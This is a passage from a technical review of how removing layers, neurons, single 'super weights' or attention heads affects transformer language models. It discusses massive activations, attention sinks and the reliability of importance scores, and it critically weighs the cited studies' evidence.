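| 11 | +63,419% | 4,323 |
| 14 | +5.0% | 19.4 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 18.5 |
| 24 | +115% | 26.8 |
| 29 | 0.0% | 1,289 |

The zeros for the first and last layers are almost certainly artefacts. The averaging formula needs a neighbour on each side, and these layers have only one, so the experiment probably left them unchanged. The noise test produced very different results, especially for the last layer. The zero for the first layer also conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' results and with nearly every other study of single-layer removal.

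Averaging is also a strange way to simplify a layer. Neuron 5 in one layer has no particular connection to neuron 5 in the next, so the average mixes unrelated weights. The paper's measurements are consistent with this. In every type of matrix, the change in weights from one layer to the next had a correlation of about −0.50 with the following change. We would expect that value if the weights in different layers were unrelated, because both changes involve the middle layer's weights, with opposite signs. Wietrzykowski instead interprets it as a sign that layers compensate for one another. Replacing a layer with such a mixture can do more harm than skipping it, because the mixture adds a wrong update to the stream instead of none.

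Still, layer 11 was by far the most fragile layer under both approximations, so its importance probably isn't an artefact of the averaging. The evidence that layers 14 and 17 make the model worse is weaker, because Wietrzykowski measured perplexity on only ten sentences, and a small improvement on so little text could easily be due to chance.

### Why a layer that changes little can still be essential

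The most direct challenge to the cosine score comes from Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They prove that the layer with the lowest score in a model can also be one that the model can't do without. For any labelled dataset without repeated inputs, and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer with these properties:

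- It classifies every example correctly.
- Its lowest-scoring layer has a cosine score of ε.
- Removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

A simplified version of the construction has a stream with three coordinates. The first two are the scores for classes A and B, and the model doesn't use the third when it answers. The right answer is always A. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first coordinate to that same coordinate and subtracts 100 from the third.

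| | Complete model | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | A | B |

Layers 1 and 3 have cosine scores of about 0.99, while layer 2 has a score of 0.00005. We can make layer 2's score as small as we like by replacing 100 with a larger number. This works because layer 3 amplifies the small change that layer 2 makes, while the other layers make large changes in a coordinate that doesn't affect the answer. The example is an extreme case in which the loss is steep in one direction and flat in another.

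The theorem shows that a low score can't guarantee that a layer is safe to remove, but not how often removing a low-scoring layer harms a trained model. To find out, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Removing a layer with a higher cosine score should reduce accuracy more, so a perfect linear relationship would give a correlation of −1. The correlation between score and change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, which means the scores explain about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance.

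These correlations leave out the first two and last two layers, which Hinostroza and colleagues set aside as obviously important. Including them would probably have made the cosine score look better. The correlations also pool ten datasets. The damage varies between datasets but the score hardly does, so part of the weakness of the correlations reflects differences between tasks. The cosine score misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8% of cases, but this is less damning than it sounds because the paper counts any deviation from the exact rank among 28 layers as an error, and random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time. When the paper counts only substantial errors, the score failed in 53.6% of cases.

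Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest real example. Its cosine score is very low, so a method based on the score would remove it early. Hinostroza and colleagues measured the damage as

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

counting any accuracy below chance as equal to chance. If the full model scores 75% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and removing a layer brings it down to 50%, the result is 0.5. On this scale, removing layer 16 cost OLMo an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and reduced it to guessing on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions. Layer 8 was also critical.

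Negative values mean that the model did better without the layer. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics exercises, and lowered it by about 6% on a set of programming tasks. For both datasets, accuracy was the share of examples whose last token the model predicted correctly, so a higher score may show that the layer interfered with predicting how the text ends rather than with doing mathematics.

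A layer's importance also depends on which other layers are present. Once Mistral had lost layer 23, some layers that had seemed harmful became neutral or useful. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore removed one layer at a time and measured again after each removal, which left Mistral with 44% accuracy on MathInstruct. Measuring all the layers once and removing the worst quarter would have left it with 22%.

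### A second look at reasoning

Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated Gromov and colleagues' test of reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B, but chose which layers to remove by measured accuracy instead of cosine similarity. The model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, compared with 78.9% for the full model. Removing two layers did minimal harm on GSM8K. The immediate decline that Gromov and colleagues saw therefore came partly from removing the wrong layers, and it doesn't show that the model needs every layer for these tasks.

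The retest also differed from Gromov and colleagues' experiment in three other ways. Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove using HellaSwag's own training questions, which fitted the pruned model to that test. They also removed layers one by one, whereas Gromov and colleagues removed a continuous run. Even with cosine scores, removing layers one by one made the decline on HellaSwag less abrupt. Finally, they used Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than Llama-2-70B.

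The cosine score remains popular mainly because it is fast to compute. Removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B took about 9 minutes with cosine scores and 4.6 hours with measured accuracy. Retraining the model after removal, called healing, also reduces much of the difference in performance between selection methods. After healing, a model that had lost a random quarter of its layers performed nearly as well as one that had lost a quarter chosen by either score. Performance after healing is therefore weak evidence about what the removed layers did, because the remaining layers may have learned to compensate.

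### How the task and the scoring change the answer

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in two ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

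With likelihood scoring, the results were similar on other tasks. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference. In a retrieval test, where the model must find the value that belongs to a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, and removing a later one had almost no effect. Removing some middle layers, including 8 and 10, also lowered the older LLaMA-1-7B's accuracy on this test.

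On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, Qwen3-8B was sensitive to the loss of layers at several depths. With four worked examples in the prompt, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered its score by more than 50 points in the worst cases. These results only partly support Song and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning depends heavily on the deeper layers. Layer 35 is the final layer of Qwen3-8B, and its importance may not be specific to reasoning, since the final layer of Llama-2-7B was also important for ordinary text. In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with step-by-step reasoning, the largest losses came from shallow and middle layers.

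Long answers may also be fragile because they contain more tokens that could be wrong. Suppose an answer takes 100 tokens and a single wrong token makes it wrong. If removing a layer raises the error rate per token from 0.1% to 1%, accuracy falls from 90% to 37%. On a test that needs only one token, the same change would lower accuracy from 99.9% to 99%. A layer can therefore look essential to reasoning when removing it only makes each token slightly less reliable.

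But length can't be the whole explanation. Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy stayed flat at first as they removed layers, much as it did without the reasoning. Perhaps a mistake in a written argument about a factual question does less harm than a mistake in a calculation. The full model scored only about 43% this way, compared with about 69% when it answered directly, so the test may also have measured the model's knowledge poorly.

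In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that removing certain layers cut accuracy on mathematics by up to 80%, but they found no critical layers for factual recall. The layers critical for mathematics stayed the same after instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). These layers also changed the residual stream most, so the amount of change may be a better guide to a layer's importance for mathematics than it was for OLMo.

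### What recurs across models

The most consistent finding is that the first layer or two are important. This holds in the Llama models and Mixtral, and on every task Zhang and colleagues tried. In *ADEPT*, which presents a method for training models on new subjects, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that skipping early layers raised the next-token loss more than skipping other layers did in three Qwen3 models and Llama-3-8B. The last layer is also important in several models, though there is less evidence for this.

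After the first few layers, importance follows no common pattern. In the *ADEPT* measurements, it gradually decreased with depth. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports the opposite for two 80-layer models. Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000 in these models, but among the later layers, removing deeper ones did more damage. One of the two models used pre-normalization, which should make deep layers redundant according to Men and colleagues' explanation.

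Researchers also disagree about the middle layers. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) describes some studies that find them largely redundant and others that find them essential for more complex abilities. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much skipping a layer disturbed the updates of later layers, and found the largest effects for middle layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that layers in the second half of a model depend very little on one another, although nearly all of them affect the prediction of the current token. Removing a deep layer could therefore do little harm, because the model loses only that layer's own contribution. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025)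 found that models similarly under-use their depth across several sizes of Qwen2.5 and different kinds of training and tasks.

The middle layers that a model can't do without seem to differ from model to model: layers 8 and 16 in OLMo, 11 in SmolLM2, and 6 and 23 in Qwen3-8B. Hinostroza and colleagues also tracked layers during the training of OLMo and Pythia, and saw their importance rise and fall between checkpoints without a clear trend. It would therefore be risky to apply one model's list of critical layers to another.

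### Why the early layers matter

Gromov and colleagues expected shallow layers to matter more because removing one changes the input to every later layer. This suggests that importance should decline gradually with depth, which fits the *ADEPT* results but not the sudden drop after the first parts in Zhang and colleagues' models, or the rising damage in the 80-layer models. Later layers can also undo part of an early error, as they did when Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B.

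The first layer may also matter because the stream is still short when the layer acts, so removing its update causes a large relative error. This probably contributes, but it can't be the only reason. The other 80-layer model in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* normalizes the stream after each addition, which limits the stream's growth, yet that model's first layer was also critical. Balogh's results also suggest that the first layer is critical in Pythia-2.8B, where just replacing its feed-forward part with a linear approximation did severe damage, but not in GPT-2 Large.

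Zhang and colleagues propose that the first parts of the model turn the token vectors into a form that all later layers need. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core* describes a similar view, in which early layers combine tokens into larger units, such as whole words. This seems to be the best explanation for why the damage is so concentrated and appears on every task. But it remains a hypothesis, because we can't tell from removing a layer whether later layers lacked something essential or merely received an unfamiliar input.

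The strongest evidence that early layers don't have to be important comes from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the vectors in LLaDA's early layers are almost identical across more than 15 layers, and that those layers tolerate heavier pruning than later ones. Much of this similarity comes from one extremely large value, and the similarity shrinks when that value is excluded. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers differ clearly from one another. The pattern also doesn't appear in DREAM-7B, a diffusion model whose developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary next-token model. The importance of early layers therefore seems to depend on how a model was trained, not only on their position.

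## Can removing a few neurons, or one weight, disable a model?

Removing a single weight can disable some language models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model's perplexity on the WikiText-2 test rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Some other models seem to collapse this way only when several parts are removed at once.

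These weights are rare exceptions, since removing a single neuron usually has no measurable effect. They matter because they create an enormous value in the residual stream, and later layers depend on that value. Researchers discovered these enormous values before tracing them to single weights.

### Outlier features and massive activations

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) set out to run large models with eight bits per number. Simple rounding worked tolerably for models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters but failed for one with 13 billion, raising its perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. It failed because a few coordinates in the model's internal vectors had values up to 20 times as large as the rest, which made the rounding coarser for all the others.

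A coordinate counted as an outlier feature if its values reached a size of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 of these large values on a single text, all in the same six coordinates. Setting those six to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing six random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described values far larger and rarer than those in outlier features in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They loosely define a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also at least roughly 1,000 times the median. It is a single number at one coordinate of one token, whereas an outlier feature is a coordinate that is large for many tokens. Llama-2-7B has at most four massive activations per text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and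 at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median value is 0.2. The model also has ten outlier features, none of them in either coordinate.

Sun and colleagues changed these few values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. Accuracy is the average over five question-answering tests.

| | Original | Set to zero | Set to their average |
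|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive activations, but they carry almost no information about the prompt, since replacing them with a constant works just as well. This is an extreme example of how a component's measured importance varies with what replaces it.

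### From the huge value to the weight behind it

Massive activations appear abruptly. In Llama-2-7B they are absent after the first layer and present after the second, and they then stay nearly constant until the last few layers. Yu and colleagues found that they arise at the last step of the feed-forward part, the multiplication by W_down. This step computes each coordinate j of the output as

yⱼ = Σₖ hₖwₖⱼ

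where hₖ is the value of neuron k and wₖⱼ is the weight that connects neuron k to coordinate j. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons with values of about 0.1 and weights of about 0.02, with random signs. The sum is then typically about 0.2. If one neuron has a value of 500 and a weight of 2, their product of 1,000 swamps everything else. Neither the neuron nor the weight can produce such a value alone.

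Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. They find it with a single prompt:

1. Run the prompt and record the largest input to W_down and the largest output from it in every layer.
2. Find the layer where both are exceptionally large.
3. Read off which neuron has the large input and which coordinate has the large output. The weight that connects them is the super weight.
4. Set it to zero and repeat, until the huge values have mostly gone.

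In Llama-7B, the procedure locates the weight in the third layer that connects neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968. Most of the models they examined have one to three super weights, and Phi-3-mini has six. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight is in the second layer and writes to coordinate 2533, where Sun and colleagues saw the largest values. The layers and coordinates also match in Llama-2-13B. Fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have their super weights in the same places as the originals.

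| Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Without the super weight, huge value restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make a weight important.

The last row shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because of the huge value. Yu and colleagues conclude that restoring the value recovers about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because two of the seven restored scores look miscopied. They are identical to the original model's scores to two decimal places, although accuracy on the word-prediction test Lambada was still only 12.8%, compared with 73.5% originally. On the other five tests, restoring the value recovers about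 31% of the loss.

Either way, most of the damage remains. This may be partly because a super weight affects its coordinate for every token, not only the one with the huge value. Removing the super weight also shifts probability towards common function words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

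### What the huge value does to later layers

RMSNorm, the usual way to rescale the stream before each part of a layer, divides every coordinate by the root mean square of them all:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √( (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d )

where γᵢ is a learned scale factor. Llama-2-7B has d = 4,096. If one coordinate of a token is 2,600 and the others are about 0.2, the root mean square is about 2,600 / 64, or 41. Leaving out γ, the large coordinate becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.005. If we set the large coordinate to zero, the others become about 1, or 200 times as large. Changing one number thus gives the next layer a completely different input for that token.

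The huge value makes the rescaled vector nearly the same whatever the token was, so attention processes the token in nearly the same way in every text. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps in Llama-2-7B. In the third layer, coordinate 2533 of the first token's rescaled vector is 263 times the average size of the vector's coordinates. Each attention head turns this vector into a key and compares it with each later token's query to determine how much that token attends to the first. In many heads, nearly all queries match this key, so most attention goes to the first token.

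Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 100%, so a head with nothing useful to collect puts its attention on a sink instead of spreading it over tokens whose information it doesn't need. Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. They found that the sink tokens added almost the same values to the attention output for every token in the text, as a constant would.

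The constant seems to matter more than the huge value that produces it. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. This model performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations.

### Why the first token, and why so large?

The first token differs from the others because it can attend only to itself. Later tokens receive an average over several earlier ones, and averaging reduces variation. Li and colleagues tested this by preventing a token partway through a text from attending to earlier tokens, and that token became a sink. Amplifying how far the token's attention output deviated from the average also made it a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so the variation matters, not just the length of the vector.

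Neuron 7890 in the second layer responds strongly to this variation. Its output weights are close to zero for most coordinates but large for a few, including coordinate 2533. The weight connecting the neuron to coordinate 2533 is the super weight that Yu and colleagues had found with a different method.

The gated feed-forward part helps explain the value's size. Before its output weights, a SwiGLU neuron computes (x · u) × SiLU(x · g), and SiLU(z) is close to z for large z. When x aligns strongly with both u and g, doubling both dot products roughly quadruples the result. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) calls this quadratic amplification and finds it in only a few early layers. Once a layer has written the value, the residual stream carries it forward. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* attributes the value's sudden decay to layers with negative eigenvalues,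 which write against the direction of the vector they receive.

The layer that creates the huge value sometimes comes after the first few. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that it is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. When they weakened the value's influence on attention without removing it, a fine-tuned version of the model improved from 53.8% to 54.3% on the MMLU knowledge test and from 86.7% to 87.5% on a set of science questions. The usual strength of the sink may therefore not be the best, though these gains are small.

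In a trained model, the huge value produces the sink, but during training the sink may cause the huge value to develop. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that attention also determines where corrections go in training. If many later tokens attend to the first one, their corrections to its value vector add up. RMSNorm passes back smaller corrections when its input is larger, so a huge value would reduce their combined effect on the token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that when researchers weakened the corrections that pass through the value vectors, massive activations shrank but attention sinks persisted.

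Experiments with gates, learned multipliers that can shrink a part's output, give mixed results. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate cut the average largest value in a small model from 74.9 to 36.2 without a matching fall in attention to sinks. However, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating reduced both massive activations and the concentration of attention in Pythia-410M. A model can therefore have attention sinks without very large massive activations, although the two usually develop together.

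### Three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of neurons that disable a model when removed together. They ran a two-stage search on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers first gave the model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and added random noise to the token vectors 100 times. They ranked neurons by how much the noise changed their values on average. Starting with the top-ranked neuron, they set one more to zero at each step until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. Finally, they measured the damage on other texts.

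The search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons in every model. The table shows some of the results on WikiText-103.

| Model | Neurons removed | Original perplexity | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1,580,000 |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11 | 12.4 | 401 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

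In experiments by Qin and colleagues, removing three neurons from a 72B model raised its perplexity about 2,200-fold, a complete collapse. They write that the increase was up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure is for Gemma-7B. Three models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after the removal. Guessing would normally earn some points on multiple-choice questions, but at least one of these tests accepted answers only in an exact format, which a model that produces gibberish can't follow.

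The search found the same neurons with texts in five languages, as long as the text had more than ten tokens. In the three large models, removing these neurons did far more damage than removing up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by the size of their values, or by the gradient of the loss.

Their "neurons" are different from the hidden units that this report calls neurons. Most of the critical ones appear to be outputs of W_down, so removing one deletes everything that a layer's feed-forward part writes to one coordinate of the stream. They also count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, which has only about 2.4 million hidden units. The ratio of three in 1.1 billion makes the result look more extreme than it is, but the model collapses however we count them.

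Deleting an output of W_down would also delete any massive activation written there. Qin and colleagues probably mostly rediscovered massive activations, because their ranking favours neurons whose values can change by large amounts. They argue that the critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, since the model collapses the same way at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. That result rules out a rounding problem, but it doesn't rule out outliers, because a huge value is equally huge at any precision. The weaker results from ranking neurons by size are better evidence for their view.

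### Alone or together?

Qin and colleagues removed three critical neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one after another, and asked the model for the capital of France after each removal. The probability of "Paris" was 74% after the first removal and 46% after the second, then dropped suddenly to 0.0005% after the third.

We should partly expect a sudden jump from a search that stops as soon as perplexity has risen tenfold. Qin and colleagues ran a better test on two small models with four critical neurons each, removing every possible combination of those neurons.

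| Neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, the four individual increases in perplexity add up to 1.6, so removing all four together would give a perplexity of 19.6 if the effects simply added. The actual perplexity is about 80,000 times as high. Removing them only one at a time would therefore make all four look nearly irrelevant.

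Qin and colleagues suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly connected circuit. A simpler possibility is that they back each other up. Several may write huge values for the same token, and any one may be enough to keep the attention sink working. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. However, the Llama-7B result counts against the backup explanation, because the model collapsed even though removing its super weight reduced the huge value by only 75%.

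### Did five models really have no super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, first checked whether super weights depend on the prompt. They ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in the output of W_down. Nine weight positions did so in every sample, while the next most consistent did so in only 63%, which clearly separates a stable core from the rest.

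They then removed the two super weights that Yu and colleagues list for this model, rather than all nine. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to guessing. Removing the weights at Yu and colleagues' coordinates also made four other models collapse. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose to 42,024, but it still answered 60.5% of the science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Multiple-choice accuracy greatly understated the damage, as it did with MMLU after layer removal.

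Subramanian and colleagues had no super weight coordinates for five more models, so they removed the two largest weights in the W_down matrices instead. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in all five, and they conclude that the super weight phenomenon "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Yu and colleagues had already shown that a super weight need not be the largest weight, and that thousands of other large weights are dispensable. A search by size can therefore miss a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method based on activation spikes might find critical weights that theirs misses.

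Qin and colleagues also tested close relatives of three of the five models. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B all collapsed when they removed 4 to 11 neurons, although the two Llama models were the instruction-tuned versions. These models do depend on a few critical parts, but not necessarily on any single weight. Removing any one critical neuron from the two Llama models had almost no effect, which suggests that removing any single weight feeding those neurons would not disable the models either. Showing that a model has no super weights would require tracing the activation spikes to the weights that cause them, removing those weights separately and together, and finding that the model still works.

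### Important weights can be hard to train

If a few weights matter so much, training only those might be enough to adapt a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B on the same science questions. They compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix, which changes every weight in it while training few parameters.

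| What they trained | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the W_down matrices | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| LoRA on the W_down matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

Training random weights helped, so the failure doesn't come from training only a few weights or from choosing W_down. But the random result comes from a single run.

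A likely reason for the failure is the size of the inputs. Changing the weight wₖⱼ by a small step changes the output by that step multiplied by hₖ, the value of the neuron. If hₖ is 1,000 times the usual size, the same step changes the output 1,000 times as much. Subramanian and colleagues used the optimizer AdamW, which takes steps of roughly similar size for all weights, so steps that suit ordinary weights can be far too large for weights with such large inputs. They add that the errors can compound, because a larger output leads to a larger correction. They used one learning rate throughout, and a lower one might have avoided the collapse.

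The experiment is also weaker evidence about super weights than its labels imply. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 trained weights were not super weights, and were probably just large. The trained weights changed by an average of 8%. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weights of several other models by factors of up to 3, a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy. An 8% change to two super weights is therefore unlikely to destroy a model by itself. The experiment supports the more limited conclusion that the weights with the largest values or effects are not necessarily the best ones to train.

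### Why averages miss a single weight

The W_down matrix in each layer of OLMo-1B has 2,048 × 8,192 entries, or about 16.8 million. Subramanian and colleagues report that their super weights are about 58 times as large as their neighbours. If the neighbours are typical, one such weight accounts for

58² / 16,800,000 ≈ 0.0002

of the matrix's squared norm, or 0.02%. Even a weight four times as large would account for only about 0.3%.

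The two super weights of OLMo-1B are in the same matrix, and deleting both causes a squared relative error of about 0.0004 in that matrix. The deletion raised perplexity by about 48,000, whereas the linearity theorem would predict a rise of 0.016 even with a sensitivity coefficient of 40, which is far above the average that Malinovskii and colleagues' results imply.

The theorem fails here because it assumes that errors of the same size do equal harm in every direction, and because deleting a super weight has large effects. A matrix can have a low coefficient when measured with random noise and still contain a weight whose removal disables the model. Noise as large as a typical 4-bit rounding error changes each entry by about a tenth of the typical weight. That is only 0.17% of a weight 58 times as large, so the model still produces its huge value.

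Averages over the values in the residual stream have the opposite problem, because one massive activation can outweigh all the ordinary values together. An activation of 2,600 adds as much to a sum of squares as about 170 million values of 0.2, and a text of 4,096 tokens in Llama-2-7B has only about 17 million values per layer. A method that minimizes total squared error may therefore fit that one value well and the rest badly. This may be why Whipp's linear fit to GPT-2's third layer looked nearly perfect overall but fitted most coordinates poorly, since GPT-2 also has massive activations.

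### Super experts

Mixture-of-experts models also have massive activations. In Mixtral-8x7B, Sun and colleagues found values of up to 7,100, compared with a median of 0.3. They occur at the first token, at punctuation and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". They appear in two coordinates, and the super weight of Mistral-7B writes to one of these, 2070. Mistral-7B is from the same developer but is not a mixture-of-experts model, so the two models may share a mechanism.

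Each token uses only a few experts, so a token's huge value has to come from the experts that process it. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal, and that such "super experts" are common in open mixture-of-experts models. Dividing a feed-forward part into experts therefore doesn't spread importance evenly. It may also make critical parts easier to remove by accident, because developers often shrink these models by deleting whole experts. If they ranked experts by how many tokens each one processes, an expert that matters mainly for the first token would look almost unused.

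## How far can an importance score be trusted?

A part's importance score depends on which tokens are used to measure it, even with what seems the most direct method, which is to remove the part and measure the damage. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored the parts of small reasoning models on two different sets of tokens. In two of the models, pruning by the worse of the two scores lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points more than pruning by the better one.

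"Important" can also mean different things. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) found that in transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers that are most damaging to skip tend not to be the ones that fine-tuning changes most.

### The answer is already in the reasoning

Mishra studied the importance of attention heads, the units inside an attention part that each calculate their own attention weights, in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and two were ordinary Qwen2.5 models. Mishra replaced one head's output at a time with its average and recorded how much the loss rose on certain tokens in 128 correct solutions to GSM8K problems.

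Scoring the final answer usually tests only whether the model can copy a result already stated in its reasoning, even though that answer is what counts as right or wrong. In the distilled 1.5B model, the average loss on the answer tokens was 0.00065, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. When Mishra deleted the reasoning from the context, the loss rose by 1.65 and the corresponding probability fell to about 19%.

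Removing a typical head doesn't stop the model from copying, so most heads score almost zero. In this model, one head accounted for 97% of the total score. The other 335 shared only 3%, which is very little to rank them by. Answer tokens were almost as easy to predict in the other three models. Across all four models, the rankings from answer tokens and reasoning tokens had a correlation of only 0.12 to 0.35.

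Mishra then pruned each model by both scores, removing the number of heads at which pruning by the reasoning score roughly halves accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | Heads pruned | Extra points lost with the answer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 63.0% | 40 of 336 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.0% | 44 of 336 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled 7B | 71.2% | 118 of 784 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
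| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 118 of 784 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

Half of 63% is about 31 points, so a model that loses another 27.6 solves almost nothing. Ranking heads by the size of their weights worked about as badly. The 7B results are inconclusive. Mishra ran the smaller models five times each but the larger ones only three times, and the three runs of the distilled 7B model gave differences of −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points.

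The copying problem may not be the main reason for the drop in performance. Mishra also scored heads on the final answer with the reasoning deleted, so the model couldn't copy the answer and its prediction loss was large. Pruning by this score reduced performance just as much, by 27.6 and 35.9 points in the two 1.5B models. The answer tokens measure only whether the model can copy the answer from the reasoning, or guess it when the reasoning is deleted. At test time the model has to write a long chain of correct reasoning, and only the reasoning tokens measure that ability.

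Mishra also scored heads by replacing their outputs with an average but pruned them by setting weights to zero, and Li and Janson's results suggest that the choice between the two can matter a lot. The mismatch affects all the scores, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between them, but it may partly explain why removing about an eighth of the heads halved the accuracy even with the best score.

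### Single neurons fall below the measurement floor

Mishra next tried to score neurons in the distilled 1.5B model, which has 8,960 in each layer and 250,880 in total. To find the smallest effect the experiment could detect, Mishra made a sham change about the size of a numerical rounding error, which moved the loss on reasoning tokens by about 0.0001. Removing a single neuron typically moved the loss by 0.000024, too little to distinguish from rounding error.

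We can test whether a ranking is reproducible by computing it separately on two halves of the data. For single neurons, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
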